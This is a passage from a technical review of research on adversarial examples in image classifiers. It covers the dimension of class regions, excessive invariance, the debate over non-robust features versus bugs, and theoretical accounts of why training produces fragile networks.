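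The other estimate, 2NN, compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In a $d$-dimensional set, the second distance is more than $\mu$ times the first for a fraction $\mu^{-d}$ of samples. The median ratio is therefore about 1.07 in 10 dimensions and 1.001 in 500. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with $d$, so the high values below are only lower bounds, even with a million samples.

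| Network | Input values | Participation ratio: network's set | Participation ratio: natural images of a class | 2NN: network's set | 2NN: natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 | about 150 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
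| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, gives a similarity score instead of a class probability, so Salvatore and colleagues used the set of all images that score at least 0.6 against a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom". The set for a caption of random letters had about the same dimension as the set for a meaningful caption. The 0.6 threshold excludes most real photographs, which typically score about 0.3 against a simple caption.

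Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks assign to each class exponentially many images that people would not put there. They call this "exponential misalignment".

### Why a higher-dimensional set can be closer to every image

A line drawn through a room is far from most points in the room, while a sheet of the same width passes closer to more of them. Salvatore and colleagues make this precise with a toy model, in which the perceptual manifold is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is

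$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distance}^2]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac d6}-R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. The ellipsoid has no width in $D-d$ of the directions, so each of those contributes the full 1/6. In the remaining $d$ directions, the image is about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first $R$ of that distance.

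For CIFAR-10 inputs, the first term is 510 for a 10-dimensional ellipsoid and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. In a simulation with radii between 6 and 30, the total fell from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rose.

The formula also shows that high dimension alone does not bring a set close to most of image space. If $R$ is close to zero, the two terms add up to about $D/6$, or 512, whatever the set's dimension. A set can extend a tiny amount in all 3,072 directions and still have negligible volume and be far from almost every point. Even the simulation's squared distance of 50 corresponds to a distance of about 7, four times the length of the longest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows. The toy model explains why distance should fall with dimension, but not why ordinary networks fail within the usual budget.

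### Eighteen networks of different robustness

The theory predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and that these manifolds lie farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues found both correlations across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The squared distance from a random image fell from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Both trends also held among ImageNet networks.

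Samples from most of these sets look like noise. The exceptions come from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from classes with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

This evidence is correlational. No network was trained specifically to have a lower-dimensional manifold, so the experiment cannot show whether lowering the dimension would make a network robust. Adversarial training might separately lower the dimension and increase robustness. The fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 could also contribute to the correlation. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often over 95% confident, so the threshold selects a more exceptional set of images for robust networks.

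One of the 18 networks counts against the stronger claim that robustness requires a low dimension. It has 43.21% robust accuracy, yet its classes have participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, so a network can evidently gain a lot of robustness while its perceptual manifolds still extend in thousands of directions.

The earlier paper *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) found a correlation in the opposite direction. Across many networks that had no adversarial training, those with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust to random noise and common image corruptions. Larger training sets also gave higher-dimensional regions, while training on random labels gave lower-dimensional ones. Resistance to random noise is not the same as resistance to attacks, but these results show that a lower dimension is not a general sign of a better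 network.

### Whether starting from noise inflates the dimension

A large collection of random noise images already has a participation ratio close to 3,072. For ordinary networks, the search reaches 90% confidence after a very short distance, so the sample is still mostly the noise it started as, and its frequency spectrum is flat, like that of white noise. The figure of 3,060 therefore mostly reflects how close the set is to random images. In a robust network the search has to go farther, so it can replace more of the noise with structure. This means the two predictions are not independent tests.

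Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search for the "truck" class, starting from natural images instead of noise. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two sets of distances were strongly correlated across networks. This supports using noise to measure distance, but they did not run the same check for dimension.

Fort and colleagues provide better evidence on dimension, using a different method. They took a random flat slice through a training image from another class and searched within it for an image that the network would assign to the target class. In $D$ dimensions, a flat slice of dimension $s$ and a flat region of dimension $d$ generally meet once $s+d\geq D$, so the smallest slice that works gives an estimate of $d$. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough, which puts the class regions above 3,000 dimensions.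 The choice of starting images made no difference, so the high dimension of class regions in ordinary networks is not just a result of starting from noise. Nobody has used this method to check the figure of 250 for the most robust networks.

These regions also extend well beyond static. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, moved a photograph of a goose step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier. At each step they removed the part of the movement along the gradient, because to a first approximation only that part changes the network's confidence, and added a small correction to keep the confidence high. They ended with an image that looks like the terrier but the network confidently labels "goose". Every image on the straight line back to the original goose also got that label with high confidence. They found the same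 for other pairs of classes, and in an adversarially trained network.

The human side of the comparison is weaker because Salvatore and colleagues use natural photographs to stand in for everything that people would confidently call a cat. People also recognise a cat under faint noise, which can vary in all 3,072 directions, so the full set of images that people call cats has the maximum dimension too. A fair comparison would have to measure how far each set extends as well as its dimension.

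Even the figure for photographs is somewhat uncertain. Fort and colleagues give a participation ratio of about 260 for the images in a CIFAR-10 class, rather than 10, which would mean that the most robust networks already match photographs. Their figure is hard to accept because they also report that about 98 directions hold 90% of the variance, which by the formula above limits the participation ratio to at most $98/0.9^2$, or 121.

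### Changes that the network ignores

A region that contains both geese and terriers implies another kind of failure, in which the true class changes but the network's label does not. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls inputs that produce this failure invariance-based adversarial examples. Formally, $f(x+\delta)=f(x)$ although $x$ and $x+\delta$ belong to different true classes. On graphs, the corresponding failure is called over-robustness.

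Jacobsen and colleagues built an ImageNet network that can run backwards. It turns each image into an equally long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them as class scores, and ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network was no worse a classifier than a standard ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%, and a gradient-based version of the attack also worked on an ordinary ResNet-152. The researchers blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the relevant evidence.

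Defending against ordinary adversarial examples can make this failure worse, as *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST with 40 human judges in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. To alter each digit automatically, the researchers found the most similar training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to guide the changes. They also edited some digits by hand. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.4, the judges gave a new label to 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

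An undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the digits that had been altered by up to 0.3 and that people now labeled differently. A network adversarially trained against changes of that size agreed on none. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network certified to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 63% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but a change of 0.4 is large enough to turn one digit into another.

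Choosing a smaller budget does not fully solve the problem, because some harmless changes to an image are larger, by any of the usual norms, than some changes that alter its class. A small budget leaves the network exposed to these larger harmless changes, while a large one trains it to ignore changes that alter the class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure without this defect is as hard as the classification task, since with such a measure one could label each new image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

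Attacks within the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 can also change an image so much that it no longer clearly shows its labelled class. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies (2024)* examined the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled a network with 73.71% robust accuracy. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify these images, and the team used the results to judge that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled class. In 39% of those 727, most of the human judges made the same mistake as the network. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be about 90%. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

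## Predictive patterns that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that a network's response to a faint perturbation is often reasonable, rather than a mistake as in the theories described so far. According to the paper, photographs of cats contain faint patterns that distinguish cats from dogs in new photographs as well as in the training set. People can't see these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them. An attacker can therefore change the network's answer by replacing a cat's faint patterns with a dog's, without changing anything a person would notice.

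### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation in the permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

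$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

A useful non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second for every $\gamma\ge0$, because an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image averages 0.002 above some midpoint for cats and 0.002 below it for dogs, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. A single value barely helps distinguish the classes, but the sum of all of them gives the right class 87% of the time and has a usefulness of 0.74. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move every value by 0.031, which reduces the sum's usefulness to −10.9. If the average difference from the midpoint were 0.05 instead of 0.002, the sum would still have a usefulness of 0.37 under the same attack. Ordinary training favors both kinds of feature because they correlate with the label, regardless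 of how an attacker could change them.

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. One of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), objected that under this definition every data set has non-robust features. Tanay and Griffin's sheet of paper shows why. If all the data lie on the sheet, a feature that measures left-to-right position can be robust. Adding a million times the height above the sheet creates a new feature. It has the same value as the original on every real image, because their height is zero, but a tiny vertical step reverses it. The new feature counts as useful and non-robust even though its height term has no information about the class. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructed a similar mixture. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish a real pattern in the data from a tilted boundary,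 and the case for real patterns depends on two experiments.

### Filtering the training images

The first experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. The layer before its class scores turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, and the network chooses a class from that list alone. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps to minimise

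$$\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2.$$

They gave the resulting image $x_r$ the label of $x$. Features the robust network does not use should stay roughly as they were in the random starting image, so they should no longer predict the label. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

| Training | Clean test images | Attacked, $L_2$ budget 0.25 | Attacked, $L_2$ budget 0.5 |
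|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images filtered through the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images filtered through the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4% to 48%. The control showed no gain, so the filtering procedure doesn't create robustness by itself. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the one used for filtering.

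Later tests found much less robustness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained networks on filtered images and attacked them with AutoAttack at an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. One network kept about 12% accuracy and another kept 3.5%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured 42.2% accuracy under PGD at 3/255. At 8/255, accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%.

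Crawford and colleagues also found a likely reason. They ran the filter again, using the network trained on the filtered images. The new images looked like those made with an ordinary network, which suggests that the network had learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to contain none. So the data do affect robustness, but nobody has shown that this filter isolates the robust features.

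### Training on attacked images with the wrong labels

The second experiment kept the visible content of the images but made it useless or misleading for predicting the label. Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong target class for each training image and used 100 steps of PGD to alter the image so that an ordinary network would assign it to that class. The $L_2$ budget was 0.5, about 2/255 per value if spread evenly. They then relabelled the image with the target class. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They trained a second network on this set from scratch and tested it on clean images with their true labels.

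In one version, they chose the target at random, so the visible content did not predict the label. In the other, the target was always the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer". A network that learned from the visible animals in this version would classify clean cats as deer, and its accuracy would be close to zero.

| Labels of the training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (nine groups of animals) |
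|---|---|---|
| True labels, no perturbation | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Chance | 10% | 11% |

The CIFAR-10 network trained on next-class labels gave 43.7% of clean test images their true label and only 16.2% the next class. It had learned more from the faint perturbations than from the visible objects, although both predicted its training labels. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the network trained on the resulting images gave 5.8% of clean test images their true label and 65.5% the next class.

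In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a flaw in the random version. A perturbation towards "cat" can add a faint trace of the features that people use to recognise cats. Because the rest of the visible content is unrelated to the label, even a trace helps a model predict the label. Goh attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to this leakage. The next-class version avoids this flaw because a small perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, so the visible content still points to the wrong class. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed it partly for this reason.

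*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that perturbations aren't necessary. A network trained on unmodified images that were all mislabelled also learned to classify clean test images. Wallace attributes this to a network's ability to learn from another network's errors. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a moderately accurate network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on that error learns that green suggests a frog, which is often true. They accept that this explanation also describes their own experiment. The second network learns the features that the first one used, and it could classify clean images only if those features were useful.

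Nakkiran pointed out that the experiment also implies a poisoning attack. An attacker could perturb every training image towards the next class but leave the correct labels in place. The network would then learn, for example, to associate the faint patterns of deer with the label "cat". By the symmetry of the labels, it should classify clean images as the previous class on the list 43.7% of the time, although nobody inspecting the training set would see anything wrong.

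### Why attacks transfer

If two networks learn the same faint patterns, a perturbation that replaces those patterns should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on next-class images made with a ResNet-50. When the same architectures were trained normally, attacks made on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the ones that had learned most from these images. Five architectures are a small sample, but if the vulnerability came from the quirks of each network, there would be no reason to expect this relationship.

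Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case, in which each class is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points. It fills the gap that transfer left in Tanay and Griffin's overfitting account. Suppose the classifier has two measurements:

- The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.
- The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so it is the more reliable of the two.

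The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It is right 98.7% of the time, but the centre of each class is only 0.125 from the boundary. Using just the first measurement would increase that distance to 1 but reduce accuracy to 84.1%.

Overfitting does not cause the steep tilt in the better classifier's boundary. More data would only make the tilt more precise, and every classifier trained on enough of the same data would learn the same tilt. The paper's general theorem is that, for a fixed total variance, an attack increases the loss least when the data vary equally in every direction. The classifier is fragile because the attacker measures distance the same way in every direction, while the data vary more in some directions than in others. Along the second measurement, a change of 0.1 is large relative to the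 variation in the data.

### Attacks that carry no useful pattern

Nakkiran's main argument was that some adversarial examples really are just bugs. He trained a target network $f$ and ten more networks $f_i$ of the same design, each from a different random start. He then looked for perturbations that would make the target choose the wrong class $t$ while the other ten kept the right class $y$, by minimising

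$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y).$$

With an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, these attacks fooled the target 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary PGD. But they made a newly trained network predict the same wrong class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When he repeated the next-class experiment with these perturbations, the second network learned only from the visible content, giving 2.5% of clean images their true label and 75.9% the next class.

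His run with ordinary PGD also qualifies the original result. At the same budget, the second network gave 23.7% of clean images their true label and 40.4% the next class, so the visible content had more influence than the faint patterns. With an $L_2$ budget of 2.5, it gave 33.2% their true label and 27.3% the next class, so the faint patterns had more influence. Networks can learn the faint patterns in both cases, but whether they rely more on these or on visible ones depends on the attack.

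He also built a data set with no fragile pattern to learn. Its images are all black or all white, with a little noise on each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel then changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, so here overfitting does cause the fragility, as Tanay and Griffin had proposed.

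Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They claim that fixing the bugs would not be enough, since an accurate network would still rely on fragile patterns. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations support their account of transfer, because a new network learned nothing from the attacks that didn't transfer.

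Both kinds exist, so the dispute is about their proportions. Crawford and colleagues estimated these by attacking one CIFAR-10 network and measuring how far the attack moved the average output of four others, trained identically from different random starts. They divided this shift by the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the attack affects the other networks about as much as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 means that it exploits a quirk of its target. For an ordinary network, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at a budget of 1/255, compared with 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

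Bugs may still matter at the standard budget of 8/255. PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, so with a large budget it will alter shared patterns even where a quirk would have been enough. At 3/255 the network already failed on 96% of images, and about two-fifths of those attacks were bugs by this measure. The measure also assumes that whatever transfers is a real pattern in the data, but networks of identical design could share some flaws.

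Two further results suggest that the distinction is real. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to the attacked images. Ordinary PGD images kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the images made by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label. They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average perturbation needed to alter the shared patterns stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

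### How far the patterns generalise

Li and colleagues argued that a truly useful feature should help under more than one way of learning. They filtered images through an ordinary network so that the images should contain only its non-robust features, and trained new networks on them using three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered copies of the same image as a pair. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise. They fitted a linear classifier to the features each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on ordinary images.

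On CIFAR-10, non-robust features scored 0.307 under the worst method, while robust features scored 0.791. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 with ordinary supervised training but only 0.141 with a diffusion model. Robust features scored 0.880 and 0.861, respectively. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

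The comparison is biased against non-robust features, though. Each of these images still visibly shows the random photograph it started from, which has nothing to do with its label, and a method trained without labels will mostly learn to represent that photograph. The low scores therefore show that such methods don't learn the faint patterns when stronger visible ones are present, but not that the faint patterns fail to predict the class. The transfer tests in the same paper are better evidence. Attacks transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. The faint patterns a network uses evidently depend on how it was trained as well as on the data.

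The relabelling result extends beyond everyday photographs to medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target version on five medical datasets and found accuracy well above chance on all of them. On tissue slides, the second network scored 59.24%, where guessing would give 11%. They used only random targets, so some of this accuracy could come from the leakage that Goh described.

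They also tested how ordinary and adversarially trained networks cope with blur, noise, altered contrast and other corruptions. On clean tissue slides, the ordinary network reached 88.55% accuracy and the adversarially trained network 76.08%, an instance of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On corrupted slides, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 24.89%, compared with 45.78% for the adversarially trained network. Adversarially trained networks did better under corruption on four of the five datasets. The faint patterns are real regularities, but many hold only for images produced in the same way as the training set.

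Patterns that people do not see can also mislead a network on unaltered images, according to *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). An ordinary ResNet-50 was wrong and an adversarially trained one was right on 4.28% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, while the reverse was true of 10%. When fine detail was removed from the first group, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. This is weak evidence by itself, because the network had got every image in that group wrong, so no change could lower its score. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group, but almost as many new ones joined it, as one would expect if many of them were borderline cases.

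A more informative test moved the fine detail from these images onto other images that both networks classified correctly. The ordinary network then repeated its original mistake in only 0.17% of cases. So the effect of the misleading detail depends on the rest of the picture, which makes it hard to list non-robust features one by one, as one could list visible features such as ears and tails.

### What the relabelling experiment proves

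In the next-class version, no training image labelled "deer" showed a deer, so the second network must have learned from the perturbations how to recognise deer in clean images. Some perturbations therefore carry information about the class that holds for new images, and are not just accidents of one network's weights.

The experiment can't establish that all perturbations contain predictive patterns, and Nakkiran's attacks prove that some don't. Ilyas and colleagues note that their findings leave room for other causes. It is also unclear how much more robust an ordinary network would be if it stopped using the faint patterns, since attacks that exploit only the network's own quirks succeed within the same limit on perturbation size. The experiment also doesn't show what the patterns are. They could be separate regularities in photographs or, as Gorton and Lewis suggest, combinations of useful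 features that interfere with one another inside the network.

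## How training produces fragile models and what training on attacks changes

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassifies every test image under a standard attack, while a network that Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images still gets 45.8% right. Both learned from the same 50,000 photographs, so the difference must come from training. Theorists have suggested that robust learning needs more data than networks usually get, that gradient descent tends to find fragile solutions, and that most networks are too small to fit noisy data smoothly. Each suggestion is based on a theorem about a much simpler case than a photograph classifier.

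### Robust learning can need far more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the number of examples needed for ordinary and for robust accuracy. Write $d$ for the number of input values and $n$ for the number of training examples. In their Gaussian model, each class is a round cloud of points. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

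$$x=y\mu+\sigma g,$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of the positive class and $g$ is independent standard normal noise in every coordinate. The centre has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates are about 1 in size, and $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

A single training example $x$ with label $y$ is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner sets $w=yx$ and labels each new input by the sign of $w\cdot x$. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise nearly cancels out over thousands of coordinates, so with high probability the error is at most 1%.

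An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. The noise does not cancel in this sum, because it makes the weights larger in absolute value. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in each weight from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The classifier becomes robust roughly when $\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt n$ falls below 1, which takes about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$ examples, or $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ when the noise is as large as the model allows. For example, with 3,072 inputs, a centre whose coordinates are each $+1$ or $-1$, and $\sigma = 4.5$, a classifier learned from one example is right 99.6% of the time without an attack, but only about 58% of the time under a budget of 0.25. A classifier learned from the average of four examples is right 99.4% of the time under the same attack. The gap between the number of examples needed for ordinary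 and robust accuracy is small here, but it grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, the expected robust error is almost one half, no better than always giving the same label. After so few noisy examples, the best estimate of the centre is close enough to zero in every coordinate to fit within the attacker's budget. The attacker subtracts this estimate from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones, so that both classes have the same centre as far as anyone can tell from the training examples. The same two perturbations work against every learning method, so attacks transfer in this model too. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) notes that Bhagoji and colleagues extended the gap to other norms.

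The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every input value is either $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the pattern of its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness. But rounding each value to $+1$ or $-1$, whichever is nearer, undoes any change smaller than 1, and then one example is enough. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and adding a thresholding layer to the start of an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the layer made no significant difference.

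Schmidt and colleagues also adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that was large enough to classify its training images correctly even under attack. On test images, it was right 87% of the time without an attack but only 47% of the time with one, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new images. On SVHN, a set of over 600,000 pictures of house numbers, accuracy without an attack levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did.

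### Gradient descent can settle on a fragile network

Many networks can fit the same training data, and the training method favours some over others even though the loss has no term that favours them. This tendency is called implicit bias. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that it can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists.

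Their proof covers ReLU networks with two layers. Earlier theorems had shown that once such a network classifies all its training examples correctly, gradient descent with very small steps moves the weights $\theta$ towards a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for solving

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every example } i.$$

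The solution to this problem is the smallest weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In a linear classifier, those weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, which makes the classifier more robust. In a two-layer network, keeping the weights small can conflict with robustness.

Take $d$ training examples, where example $x_j$ has the value $\sqrt d$ in position $j$ and zero everywhere else. Half are positive and half negative. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per example, both give every example a score of exactly $+1$ or $-1$, as required:

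| | Output of hidden unit $j$, before its sign $y_j$ | Shortest perturbation that can change an answer | With 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network | $\max(0,\ 2x_j\cdot x/d-1)$ | At least $\sqrt d/2$ | At least 27.7 |
| Fragile network | $\max(0,\ x_j\cdot x/d)$ | At most $2\sqrt2$ | At most 2.8 |

The fragile network has smaller weights. In the robust network, a training example switches on its own unit and leaves all the others well below their threshold, so a small perturbation cannot switch them on. In the fragile network, the other units are exactly at their threshold, so an attacker can raise all $d/2$ negative units by $4/d$ at once, which lowers the score from $+1$ to $-1$. Many tiny effects add up, as in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues.

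The general theorem applies when the training examples are nearly at right angles to one another and not too numerous. Every network that satisfies the first-order conditions is then fragile, whatever its width or starting weights. The perturbation that fools it is a multiple of $\sum_i y_ix_i$, the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones. With $m$ examples split fairly evenly between the classes, its length is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, while a robust network could withstand perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. The same perturbation, with its sign reversed between classes, works on every training example. It also works on every such network trained on those examples, because it depends only on the data.

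For random inputs, the theorem applies only up to about $\sqrt d$ examples. Vardi and colleagues tested up to $d^{1.5}$ examples in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. One perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ still changed the label of every example whose score was close to the minimum. These examples made up at least 92% of the data. Networks with 100 hidden units were about as fragile as networks with 8,000.

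It is unclear how much of this applies to photographs, which are far from at right angles to one another. The experiments also used random labels, so the networks had no real pattern to learn, and they trained until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$, far longer than usual. Daniely cites a later proof by Melamed and colleagues that adversarial examples exist in trained networks, but it too is limited to two layers.

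### Fitting noisy data smoothly takes more parameters

Width made no difference in those experiments, but there is a different argument that small networks cannot be smooth. The Lipschitz constant of a function, $\text{Lip}(f)$, is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. If a network has Lipschitz constant $L$ and gives an image a score of 1, an attacker needs a perturbation of length at least $1/L$ to bring the score to zero.

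Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on this constant for models with $p$ parameters. With high probability, every function in the model class whose average squared training error is at most $\sigma^2-s$, for some $s>0$, satisfies

$$\text{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\frac{s}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem makes three assumptions:

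- The labels are noisy. Here $\sigma^2$ is the average variance left in the label once the input is known, so a model with a lower training error has memorised some of the noise.
- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and no parameter is larger than some polynomial in $n$ and $d$.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This means that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ differs from its average by $t$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$, for some constant $c$. Gaussian clouds and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes all qualify.

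About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ labels, but a model needs about $nd$, where $d$ is the input dimension, to fit them with a Lipschitz constant that stays fixed as the problem grows.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random and equal to $+1$ or $-1$. In high dimensions, isoperimetry makes a smooth function nearly constant over almost all inputs, so it rarely reaches both values. The probability that one given function fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms, so the probability that any fits is at most $e^{p-nd/L^2}$. This probability is tiny unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$. This lower bound on $L$ is close to the best possible, because a function with a smooth bump of the right height around each training example needs only $n(d+1)$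 parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real networks, in a discussion they call highly speculative. They guessed that MNIST images effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, so a robust network would need 1 to 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the robust networks of the time had.

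Even where its assumptions hold, the law explains less than it seems to. The Lipschitz constant measures a function's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, so a large constant does not mean that most images have an adversarial example nearby. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. The law also does not apply to a network that stops training before it fits the noise. Size does not guarantee robustness either. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) cites a type of model that stays fragile however many parameters it has.

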